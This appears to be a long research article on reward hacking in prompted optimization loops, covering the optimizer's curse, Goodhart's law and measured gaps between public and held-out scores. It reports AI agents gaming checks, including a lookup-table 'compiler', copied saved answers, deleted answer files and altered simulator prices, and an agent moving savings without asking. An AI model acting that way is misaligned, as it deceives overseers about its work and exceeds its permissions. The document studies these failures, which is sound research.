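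The usual definition of reinforcement learning doesn't require the policy to be stored in weights. A language model and its prompt together form a policy, so if each round changes the prompt in response to rewards, and the rewards go up, the policy has improved.

Others reserve the name "reinforcement learning" for training. The full title of Agrawal and colleagues' paper presents prompt evolution as a rival that "can outperform reinforcement learning." Wang and colleagues object that the model in a loop such as AlphaEvolve's never internalizes the strategies that work. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare such a model to a student who can't absorb the ideas behind an assignment. Bhan and colleagues contrast their search with TTT-Discover because theirs does no training on the problem.

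The name fits best when the candidate is an instruction or an agent that will handle many inputs, because the loop then improves a policy's average reward. For a single circle packing, "black-box optimization" is more accurate, since there is no policy to use afterwards. TTT-Discover is a mixed case because it trains weights by reinforcement learning but aims for a single excellent solution, as prompted loops usually do.

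Calling a prompted loop "reinforcement learning" can mislead people about what the model has learned. After ThetaEvolve's training, the model was better at other problems, whereas a prompted run leaves the model's abilities unchanged. The distinction matters less for reward hacking, which, as Wahi notes, can happen without changing the weights.

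## Why climbing a score selects the scorer's errors

Reward hacking can happen with fixed weights because it needs only selection by an imperfect score. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, saw it in a loop that revised essays, where a model judge's scores rose while human ratings stalled or fell. To see how selection does this, write the score of a candidate as its true value plus an error:

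S = V + E

The error E is the proxy gap. It may come from luck, when the test problems happen to suit an instruction, or from a flaw in the scorer, such as a check that ignores missing transactions.

### Half of the gain is error

Suppose V and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. A candidate picked before scoring then has an expected error of 0, so the scorer has no overall bias. The table gives illustrative rather than measured results for a search that draws several candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score.

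| Candidates | Expected score of the winner | Its expected true value | Its expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Half of the apparent gain is error, however many candidates are searched. A candidate can score high because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and here the two are equally common. The search still helps, because the best of 100 is much better than an average candidate. But a search of the same 100 with an exact scorer would have found a candidate with a true value of 2.51, and anyone who believed the winning score would expect a value of 3.55.

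Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example (quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*), three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates have normal errors with variance 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

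The size of the errors relative to the real differences therefore matters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the exact relationship for independent normal variables. If both have mean 0, candidates with score s have an average true value of

s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

The next table applies this formula to the best of 100 candidates, again as an illustration with Var(V) = 1.

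| Variance of the error | Share of the gain that is real | Expected score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 20% | 5.61 | 1.12 |

A less accurate scorer produces a worse winner with a more impressive score.

The share of score variance that comes from real differences in accuracy can also fall during a run. Suppose the true accuracies of the instructions in an early OPRO prompt have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and the sampling error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The real share is then 36/(36 + 9), or 80%. Late in the run, when the instructions all resemble one another, their true accuracies might have a standard deviation of only 1 point. With the same sampling error, the real share drops to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so late improvements are mostly luck. Testing every instruction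 on the same problems, as OPRO does, cancels part of the sampling error.

Multiplying the winner's score by the real share gives an unbiased estimate of its true value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of error the easiest to beat for that reason. But if the error variance is the same for every candidate, the correction scales all the scores by the same factor, so the same candidate still wins. The correction can change the winner only if the error variance differs between candidates. For example, with Var(V) = 1, a score of 3 with an error variance of 4 becomes 0.6, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 becomes 1.6, so the candidate with the lower original score wins.

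### Errors with heavy tails

The real share stays constant in these examples because very large errors are as rare as very large true values. If large errors are more common, a search can lose almost all of its real gain.

A candidate can reach a score of 10 with V = 5 and E = 5, or with V = 0 and E = 10. If both variables are normal with variance 1, the even split is about 72 billion times as likely. If V stays normal but large errors become rarer only with the cube of their size, an error near 10 is one-eighth as likely as an error near 5, and the candidate with V = 0 is about 34,000 times as likely as the even split. In that case, almost every candidate with such a high score is an ordinary one with a huge error.

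A distribution like this has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about a search that accepts only candidates scoring above a steadily rising threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted candidates returns to its level before any selection. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

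*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart effect, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. The paper proves that which one occurs depends on the tail of the error's distribution.

Whether the noise is independent of true value matters as much as its tail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normal with variance 1. The scorer is exact for candidates with true value below −1 or above 1, and adds normal noise with variance 4 to the rest. The noise averages 0 at every true value and has a light tail. Even so, nearly all the highest scores come from the middle group, so the average true value of the selected candidates stays bounded, whereas with independent noise it would grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of this average as 0, although it works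 out to 1.

To see what real errors look like, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. The models' scores mostly appeared to have light tails. This is reassuring about those two models, but a search may still reach extreme candidates that random samples miss. The result is also little evidence about scorers that run a program and measure its speed or cost, where one bug can produce an enormous score.

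A score with a fixed maximum, such as accuracy, can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but optimizing it can still select a worthless candidate if one can reach the maximum.

### One exploit in a hundred

Even a scorer that is exact for 99% of candidates can mislead a search. Suppose each independent proposal has a 1% chance of being an exploit. The chance of at least one exploit among n proposals is

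1 − 0.99ⁿ

Suppose also that every exploit scores 10 but has a true value of 0, and that every other candidate's score equals its true value, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The table shows the results.

| Proposals | Chance of at least one exploit | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.35 | 1.39 |
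| 20 | 18.2% | 3.35 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 7.26 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 9.95 | 0.02 |

The average true value peaks at a little over 20 proposals and then falls almost to 0, while the average score keeps rising. The decline is smooth because it is averaged over many runs. Each run returns good candidates until its first exploit appears, and from then on it returns an exploit.

Something similar happened on Cloudcast, the task of planning data transfers between cloud regions. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that the best genuine programs reached a score of about 0.01, while exploits typically scored above 0.015, so sorting by score puts the exploits first. One exploit searched the running code for the scorer's functions and tried to use them to test several plans and pick the best.

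### How a loop multiplies exploits

The 1% in this example applies only to independent proposals. In a prompted loop, the first exploit goes to the top of the archive, and later prompts present it as a success to build on.

Suppose a loop finds its first exploit at proposal 100, and half of all later proposals copy it. After 500 proposals the loop has produced about 200 exploits, while independent sampling would have produced about five. The difference matters most if someone later finds the flaw and discards the exploits. Independent sampling would leave about 495 sound candidates to choose from. The loop would leave about 300, including about 200 from after the first exploit, many of them written by a model trying to improve on an exploit.

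In the worst of their transaction-scheduling runs, Oved and colleagues found that the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. Each run had 200 proposals, so a constant 1% chance of an exploit per proposal would have produced about two.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) warns that one such program can dominate parent selection and make the rest of the search meaningless. The paper's system therefore keeps suspected exploits out of the parent pool. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that if the candidate is an agent design, the exploit becomes part of the design and passes to every descendant.

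A loop can also build an exploit in stages, as it can a real improvement, as long as each change raises the score. Ordinary errors can build up the same way. Suppose each edit changes the true value and the error by independent normal amounts with variance 1, and each round keeps the best of ten edits. After ten rounds, or 100 proposals, the expected score has risen by 21.8, of which 10.9 is real and 10.9 is error. The best of 100 independent candidates had only 1.77 of each. In this illustration, the loop finds a much better candidate than independent sampling, but with a much larger proxy gap.

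Errors build up this way only if they come from lasting features of the candidates, such as a habit that the scorer overrates. Errors from a lucky or unlucky sample disappear when the loop tests the candidate on fresh data.

Some exploits spread without imitation. *Reward hacking and Goodhart's law by evolutionary algorithms* retells a case from blind evolution, in which the scorer compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many plainly broken programs suddenly had perfect scores because one program had deleted the answer files. In the terms of *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this exploit used a gap in the environment's constraints, not a badly chosen score.

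### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart made the general observation in 1975, when he remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this happens into four types.

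- **Regressional.** Selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. The example with two normal variables is this variant, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid it.
- **Extremal.** The score tracks true value among ordinary candidates but not among extreme ones. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for.
- **Causal.** Changing something that usually accompanies quality raises the score but not the quality. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
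- **Adversarial.** Another agent with its own goal acts on the measure. In the story behind the term "cobra effect," colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Independent sampling only selects among candidates, so mainly the first two variants apply to it. A prompted loop also edits candidates, often after reading a critique, so the causal variant applies as well. The meta-prompt sets a higher score as the proposer's goal, much as the authorities in the cobra effect paid for dead snakes. A proposer that understands the scorer could write for the scorer instead of doing the task.

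Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability describes the outcome, whichever mechanism produced it. A set of candidates is hackable if the score puts any two of them in the wrong order. With S = V + E, this happens when the worse candidate's error exceeds the better one's by more than the difference in their true values. If V and E are independent normal variables with equal variance, one random pair in four is in the wrong order, so almost any large set of candidates is hackable. Yet the highest-scoring of 100 candidates is still well above average in true value. Skalse and colleagues made their definition this strict to avoid assuming anything about the path a search takes.

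### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true value changes as selection gets stronger. Their main method was best-of-n, which is independent sampling with n candidates. They measured its strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the distribution of winners, P, is from the distribution of ordinary samples, Q:

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

For best-of-n the sum has a simple form. Let u be the fraction of ordinary samples that score below x. Best-of-n makes x more likely by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹, because x can come from any of the n draws and wins if the other n − 1 score lower. The average of log u over the winners is −1/n, so the divergence is

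KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a divergence of 1.40 for the best of 10, 3.62 for the best of 100 and 5.91 for the best of 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper limit. For instance, if a model always writes the same answer, the divergence is 0 for every n.

Measuring true value with people would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then selected answers by the proxy score and checked them with the gold model. With d = √KL, the average gold score of the winners followed

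R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy model. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for illustration, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which is about the best of 150, and returns to its starting level at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 samples per question, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

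Single questions are much less regular than the average. One riddle asked what is full of holes but still holds water.

| Samples | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The sponge is the right answer, but the proxy model preferred a tornado as soon as one turned up.

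If the scorer's error were only normal, independent noise, true value would have kept rising, so the fall in the average gold score shows that something more was involved. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. Kwa and colleagues agree that the error must not have been independent of true value, because the reward models they tested had light tails.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but it followed a different formula, d(α − β log d), and diverged much more for the same gain. Divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing methods. The best-of-n formula doesn't apply to a prompted loop, because each round samples from a distribution that depends on the outputs selected in earlier rounds.

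The models in these experiments belong to the GPT-3 family, so the exact curves are now mainly of historical interest. Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere:

- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.
- *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls as n grows.
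- Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a new formula and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. It explains 97 to 99% of the variation in their results.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall in true value inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. But it doesn't happen with every imperfect score, since true value never falls in the example with two normal variables.

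### When climbing is safe

Climbing is safe when the scorer is exact, as in FunSearch's cap set search, though even an exact scorer measures only the goal that someone wrote down. Oved and colleagues used circle packing and the Heilbronn problem as controls because the scorers for those problems also validate each result.

An inexact scorer is safe enough if its errors are small beside the differences that matter. Suppose that every candidate the search can reach has an error between −δ and +δ. Let w be the winner and b the truly best candidate the search has tried. Then

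V(w) ≥ S(w) − δ ≥ S(b) − δ ≥ V(b) − 2δ

If the score is always within one point of the true value, the highest-scoring candidate is at most two points worse than the best candidate tried. This holds for any proposer and any number of proposals, whether or not the errors are independent of true value.

Skalse and colleagues' example of a cleaning robot shows when a scorer's errors can put a worse plan ahead of a better one. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, but the scorer counts 1 for each. The scorer ignores differences between the rooms, yet it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3, however, the scorer ranks cleaning the other two rooms, which scores 2 and is worth 2.5, above cleaning only the kitchen, which scores 1 and is worth 3.

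The limit on errors has to hold for every candidate the search might find, and testing ordinary candidates can't establish that. If 1% of proposals are exploits, someone who checks 100 random candidates has a 37% chance of finding no exploits. A search that then draws 500 more has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one.

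## How far scores and real results diverge in running loops

Selection theory explains why a loop's score can rise faster than true value, but it doesn't predict how often this happens with real models and tasks. Measuring the difference requires a second evaluation that doesn't influence the loop, such as human ratings or a fuller set of tests.

### Side effects of feedback

In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) named one form of the problem "in-context reward hacking". It happens when a language model with fixed weights pursues an objective through rounds of feedback and causes harmful side effects. For example, an agent whose job is to increase engagement on Twitter might reread its earlier posts and make them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity.

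They describe two processes that lead to this. In output refinement, the model uses feedback to revise what it has written, as the Twitter agent does. In policy refinement, it uses feedback to change how it acts. Suppose an agent has to pay a bill, and the payment fails because the account is empty. If the agent then moves money from a savings account without asking, it can pay the bill, but in a way the owner may not have wanted.

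The conference slides for *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* report that both effects increased with more rounds of feedback, and that neither better prompts nor larger models solved the problem. People forget to state constraints, and models don't always follow the ones they are given. Tests on a fixed dataset miss these effects because the model's answers don't influence what it sees next.

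The Twitter agent's score may be an accurate count of engagement, but it fails because it leaves out toxicity. A scorer can also fail by using the right criteria but misjudging how well an output meets them.

### A model judge and human readers

Jane Pan and colleagues tested for that second kind of failure by having a model judge and human raters grade essays with the same rubric. They started with 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of a model graded each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall grade, and suggested improvements. Another copy rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Three people then graded each version, and no one graded two versions from the same sequence.

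With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar grades. The judge's grades then rose far above the human ones, and in the last round the human grades fell while the judge's levelled off. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of grades kept rising. GPT-4's grades were also too high, but the human grades for its essays improved in the later rounds.

An example in the paper shows how a grade can rise without much change to the essay. The judge asked for deeper reflection, and the rewriter reworded the opening paragraph and added two general sentences about leadership at the end. The grade for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the rewriter returned the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered depth to 8 and detail from 9 to 7, so some of the movement in these grades is noise.

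The divergence depended on how many earlier rounds each of the two copies had access to, which was either one or three. When both had the same number, the judge's grades clearly departed from the human ones, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. The gap was not statistically significant when the numbers differed. Jane Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of one model with the same history misread the rubric in the same way.

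They also had a fresh copy of the model grade the GPT-3.5 essays one at a time, without the history. Its grades stayed close to the human ones, so using a model as a judge did not by itself cause the inflation. But the fresh copy had no influence on the rewriting. If the loop had used its grades and suggestions, the rewriter would have worked toward those grades, and they might have become inflated too.

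This loop always continued from the latest essay, whatever its grade. Because it never selected high-scoring candidates, the divergence came from the feedback alone.

### Fast kernels and slow training

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI (2026) studied loops that do select by score. They reprinted the results in *SpecBench*, which introduces a larger benchmark. In each run, an agent edited code for 100 steps, and a tree search used a public score to choose which versions to build on. A private evaluation, hidden from the agent, showed whether the improvement was real. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, with three runs per task.

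On 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent had to speed up a kernel for a graphics processor. The public score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the private score was the speed of training a whole neural network that used it. On 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, the agent had to improve an algorithm for a problem such as scheduling or packing. The public score came from a few test cases and the private score from the full set. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one.

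By this definition, 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the algorithm runs counted as reward hacking. These rates include runs in which the agent reviewed its own search. The table shows the rates for runs without these reviews.

| Model | Kernel tasks | Algorithm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |

The models' order on the kernel tasks is exactly reversed on the algorithm tasks, so the results don't identify one model as the most prone to reward hacking. The rate also doesn't measure the size of the gap between public and private improvement. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on kernels but the largest average gap.

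The kernel rate probably includes some legitimate improvements. Suppose an operation takes 2% of training time and a new kernel makes it twice as fast. Training now takes 99% as long as before, a speedup of about 1.01. Timing noise could bring the measured speedup down to 1.00, and the run would then count as reward hacking even though the kernel is twice as fast. The label better fits other edits that Zhao and colleagues mention, which turn off the gradients needed for training, work only for a narrow set of input sizes, or change the numerical precision of the whole program.

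The gap grew during the search. At step 10, the share of kernel tasks with a public gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a private gain. By step 100, the gap was 57.8 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the real improvements and that later steps increasingly exploit the public score. The figures fit that explanation, but the gap would also grow if the later steps were merely useless. For example, a run with no gain of either kind at step 10 and only a public gain at step 50 adds to the gap without making the code slower in training.

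### Asking the agent to review its search

Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce reward hacking by having the agent check its own work. The model reviewed the history of the run, including its code changes and scores, and judged whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If it suspected so, later prompts included a warning. The table shows the average rate of reward hacking across the three models.

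| When the agent reviewed its search | Kernel tasks | Algorithm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After a significant public improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

It is hard to see why reviews after 15% of steps would help with kernels when reviews after 10% and 20% do not, so the drop at 15% may have some other cause. Reviews after an improvement had the best result on kernels and the worst on algorithms, so recommending them for a new task would be risky.

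A second experiment also found no benefit from self-review. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks with a shortcut planted in the data. The shortcut raised the public score but failed on a hidden dataset. Some agents had to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, agents engaged in reward hacking in 40 of 71 runs with these assessments and 35 of 63 without them, about 56% in both cases.

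An exploit scores just as high when the agent recognizes it, as agents often did in the BaitBench runs. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that both judges considered reward hacking contained signs that the agent had noticed the shortcut or doubted its method.

### Visible and held-out tests

SpecBench extends the comparison to whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a specification and a set of visible tests that each check one feature, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might group rows and another might join two tables, while a held-out test might do both in one query. The specification requires the features to work both alone and in combination, and a reference program for each task passes every test.

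Zhao and colleagues measure the proxy gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, and call it the reward hacking gap. Most runs came close to a perfect visible score, but their held-out scores varied widely. The gap was larger on larger tasks, reaching at most 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. In their fitted trend, the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, or about 8 points for every doubling.

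The fit has an R² of 0.21, so program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Size is also confounded with other differences between the tasks. Seven of the nine smallest tasks use Python, while all the largest use C or Go. Each step also had a time limit of 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers, so large programs had less time per line.

Stronger models, as measured by the general-knowledge test MMLU, had smaller gaps. When every model scores nearly 100% on the visible tests, the gap is about 100% minus the held-out score, so a smaller gap means the program works better. Stronger models would be expected to write better programs, so their smaller gaps don't show that they were less inclined to cheat.

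Zhao and colleagues also compared three search methods. Linear always edits the latest program and returns the last one. Autoresearch follows a single line of edits too, but keeps the program with the best visible score. AIDE is a tree search that usually builds on the highest-scoring program.

None of the three was consistently safest. With Claude Code as the coding agent, all three had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. With OpenAI's Codex, AIDE had the best held-out score and Autoresearch had the largest gap. With the open-source agent OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap.

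Linear doesn't use scores to choose which program to return, so its gap with Claude Code must come from the way the agent writes and revises programs in response to the visible tests. As searches ran longer, the typical gap stayed above zero, and the worst gaps often grew.

### Overfitting, incompetence or deliberate exploit

Calling every positive gap reward hacking combines failures with quite different causes. Four C compilers and databases from the SpecBench study illustrate the problem.

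| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table "compiler" | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Real compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

The first is a deliberate exploit. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looks up the right output. The search had already produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but AIDE chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

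The database is harder to classify. Its code for joining tables and its code for grouping rows each work alone, but they don't share the information needed for a query that uses both. This could be overfitting, where the agent shapes a program around the tested cases at the expense of others, or incompetence, where it tries to build a general database and can't. The test scores would be the same either way.

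Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler under human supervision, using a different set of tests from SpecBench's. Nobody optimized the compiler for SpecBench's visible tests, so its gap cannot come from gaming SpecBench. Nearly all of its roughly 50 held-out failures involve invalid C programs that it accepts but should reject. Its development tests checked only valid programs.

Adding the missing cases to the visible tests is one way to tell overfitting from incompetence. Zhao and colleagues added tests that combine features. The gap for the SQL database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could write a better program once the visible tests included these cases. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. Those programs may have been too difficult for the agents.

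Zhao and colleagues inspected generated programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits were rare. They much more often found programs with isolated features or gaps in unusual cases, especially among weaker models. SpecBench's headline result therefore reflects programs that don't work as well as their visible scores suggest much more than it reflects cheating.

In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 revised kernels for 22 tasks in a hill climb where only a few measured settings counted toward the score. The final kernel was at least 5% better than the original in 53 cases, but 16 of these improvements (30%) did not carry over to a held-out setting. Gallego examined and sorted all 16 failures.

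| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The kernel was tuned for the measured settings and gained little or nothing elsewhere | 9 |
| The kernel gave wrong results outside the measured settings | 2 |
| The method suited only the measured data or sizes | 3 |
| The improvement was real, but the held-out setting left no room for a speedup | 2 |

Even the first row includes both an apparent choice to favour the benchmark and what looks like ordinary overfitting. In the first case, Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for what it called "the benchmark case." The kernel became 8.14 times as fast on the measured settings but 10% slower than the original on the held-out one. In the second, Opus 4.7 restructured a shared part of the code, which made the measured setting 2.10 times as fast and the held-out setting about three times slower. It never mentioned the held-out setting in its written reasoning over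 ten rounds.

Some studies set a low threshold for failure, which inflates the count. In BaitBench, model judges that could see the hidden scores decided which runs were reward hacking. On the classification task, 69% of the runs they cleared still did worse on the hidden data, so counting every drop as a failure would have included most of the cleared runs. But the median drop in accuracy was only half a percentage point, compared with 25 points for the runs they labelled reward hacking.

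Held-out tests can also miss exploits. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, four kernels passed the held-out check because the task description had revealed the held-out setting and the model had written special code for it. When Gallego removed this information and repeated the searches, the special code disappeared.

A flaw in the scorer may leave no gap between scores and held-out results, because the held-out tests can share the flaw. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep. Two evolved programs kept everything, and the scorer did not check whether they stayed within the memory limit. Testing them on new data would not have exposed this. In the Cloudcast task used by Oved and colleagues, some programs altered the prices from which the simulator calculated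 the cost of a data transfer. Running those programs again gave the same savings, and only a comparison with the original network revealed that they were false.

The gap can be just as large when the agent writes the scorer. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models revise both a program that plays an Atari game and the tests for that program. After ten rounds, GPT-5.5's programs had perfect scores on their own tests in all five games. But they lost every point in Pong, slightly worse than random play, and scored 7.4 in Breakout, compared with 30.5 for a human player. The tests were plainly poor, but that doesn't prove the models were trying to cheat.

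Agents sometimes clearly cheat. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agents found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. Runs with this exploit reported 100% on all six sets of tests, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. Researchers find this kind of evidence by reading what the agent did. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that a model judge was highly effective at recognizing unambiguous reward hacking in programming tasks, and that held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

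*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that studies state how they decide what counts as an exploit, whether the agent could inspect the tests, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed. Weco AI's rates of 73.8% and 46.8% meet the first condition because they are based on an explicit rule, but that rule counts results without identifying why they occurred.

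### Measurements with newer models

The strongest models in SpecBench were GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced several times. Most newer studies count how often an agent takes a shortcut in a single attempt, so they more directly measure a model's tendency to cheat, but they don't measure the effect of a long search.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that the rate of reward hacking on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents' access to the internet and to the code's history, where they might find a solution, varied between tests, which may explain some of the changes. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the rate for GPT-5.6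 Sol was only 13%.

The increase up to mid-2026 contrasts with SpecBench's result that stronger models have smaller gaps. Both can be true, because a stronger model can be better at writing programs and at finding shortcuts.

Other studies disagree about which models are safe. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes from tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models no longer have the problem reported in earlier ones, but Fable 5's 73% makes this hard to accept in general. The study also found that more models tended to try to cheat on harder tasks, and it classed one flagged behaviour, on one of its twenty tasks, as ordinary engineering. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Opus and Sonnet models reached an answer without doing the work in about one run in eight, compared with half for GPT-Sol. Most of these answers matched the reference value but appeared in nothing the agent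 had read or calculated. Manual checks confirmed all 63 such verdicts for Sonnet and GPT-Sol.

The part of the gap caused by incompetence has probably shrunk. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), agents built software projects from scratch. In results for 17 projects, GPT-6 Astra with Codex passed every hidden test on 15 and at least 96% on the other two, so its score on visible tests could exceed its score on hidden tests by at most four points. The smaller GPT-6 Sol passed only 30% and 47% of the hidden tests on its two worst projects, so a large gap was still possible there.

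The closest thing to a repeat of the Weco AI kernel study is *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, from the same company. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a loop in which each candidate was the code of a research agent. They selected agents by private scores on other kinds of task, then tested three of them on kernels. The rate of reward hacking was 55% for the original agent, 39% for one from the middle of the run, and 32% for the final one. It was also 39% for an agent that engineers had developed over two years.

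The agents used the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash, throughout, so the change came from the code around it. But the test had only 38 combinations of kernel and network, so the drop from 39% to 32% is a difference of three combinations. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which code changes had reduced the rate.

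## Whether informed proposers find scorer flaws faster than blind search

All the loops in these measurements used language models to write candidates, so we can't tell from the results how much of the divergence comes from what a model knows. A proposer that understands the task may find a way around the scorer that random changes would take a very long time to reach. But it is also better at finding real improvements, and it may find those first.

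"Faster" can therefore mean that a search makes fewer proposals before its first exploit, or that it reaches an exploit before it reaches a real improvement. Let h be the chance that a proposal is an exploit, and g the chance that it is a real improvement. If both stay constant and no proposal is both, the average wait for the first exploit is 1/h proposals. Proposals that are neither don't affect the order, so the chance that an exploit comes first is

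h / (h + g)

The table uses invented rates.

| Proposer | h | g | Average wait for an exploit | Chance that an exploit comes first | Chance of an exploit within 500 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 10,000 proposals | 25% | 5% |
| Informed proposer | 0.01 | 0.09 | 100 proposals | 10% | 99% |

In this example, knowledge of the task multiplies h by 100 and g by 300. The informed proposer finds an exploit 100 times sooner but is less likely to find one before a real improvement. If knowledge raised h and g by the same factor, the proposer would find both sooner, but the chance of finding an exploit first would stay the same.

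The informed proposer makes an average of nine real improvements before its first exploit. The user avoids the exploit only if the search stops before reaching it, and a long run will almost certainly reach one.

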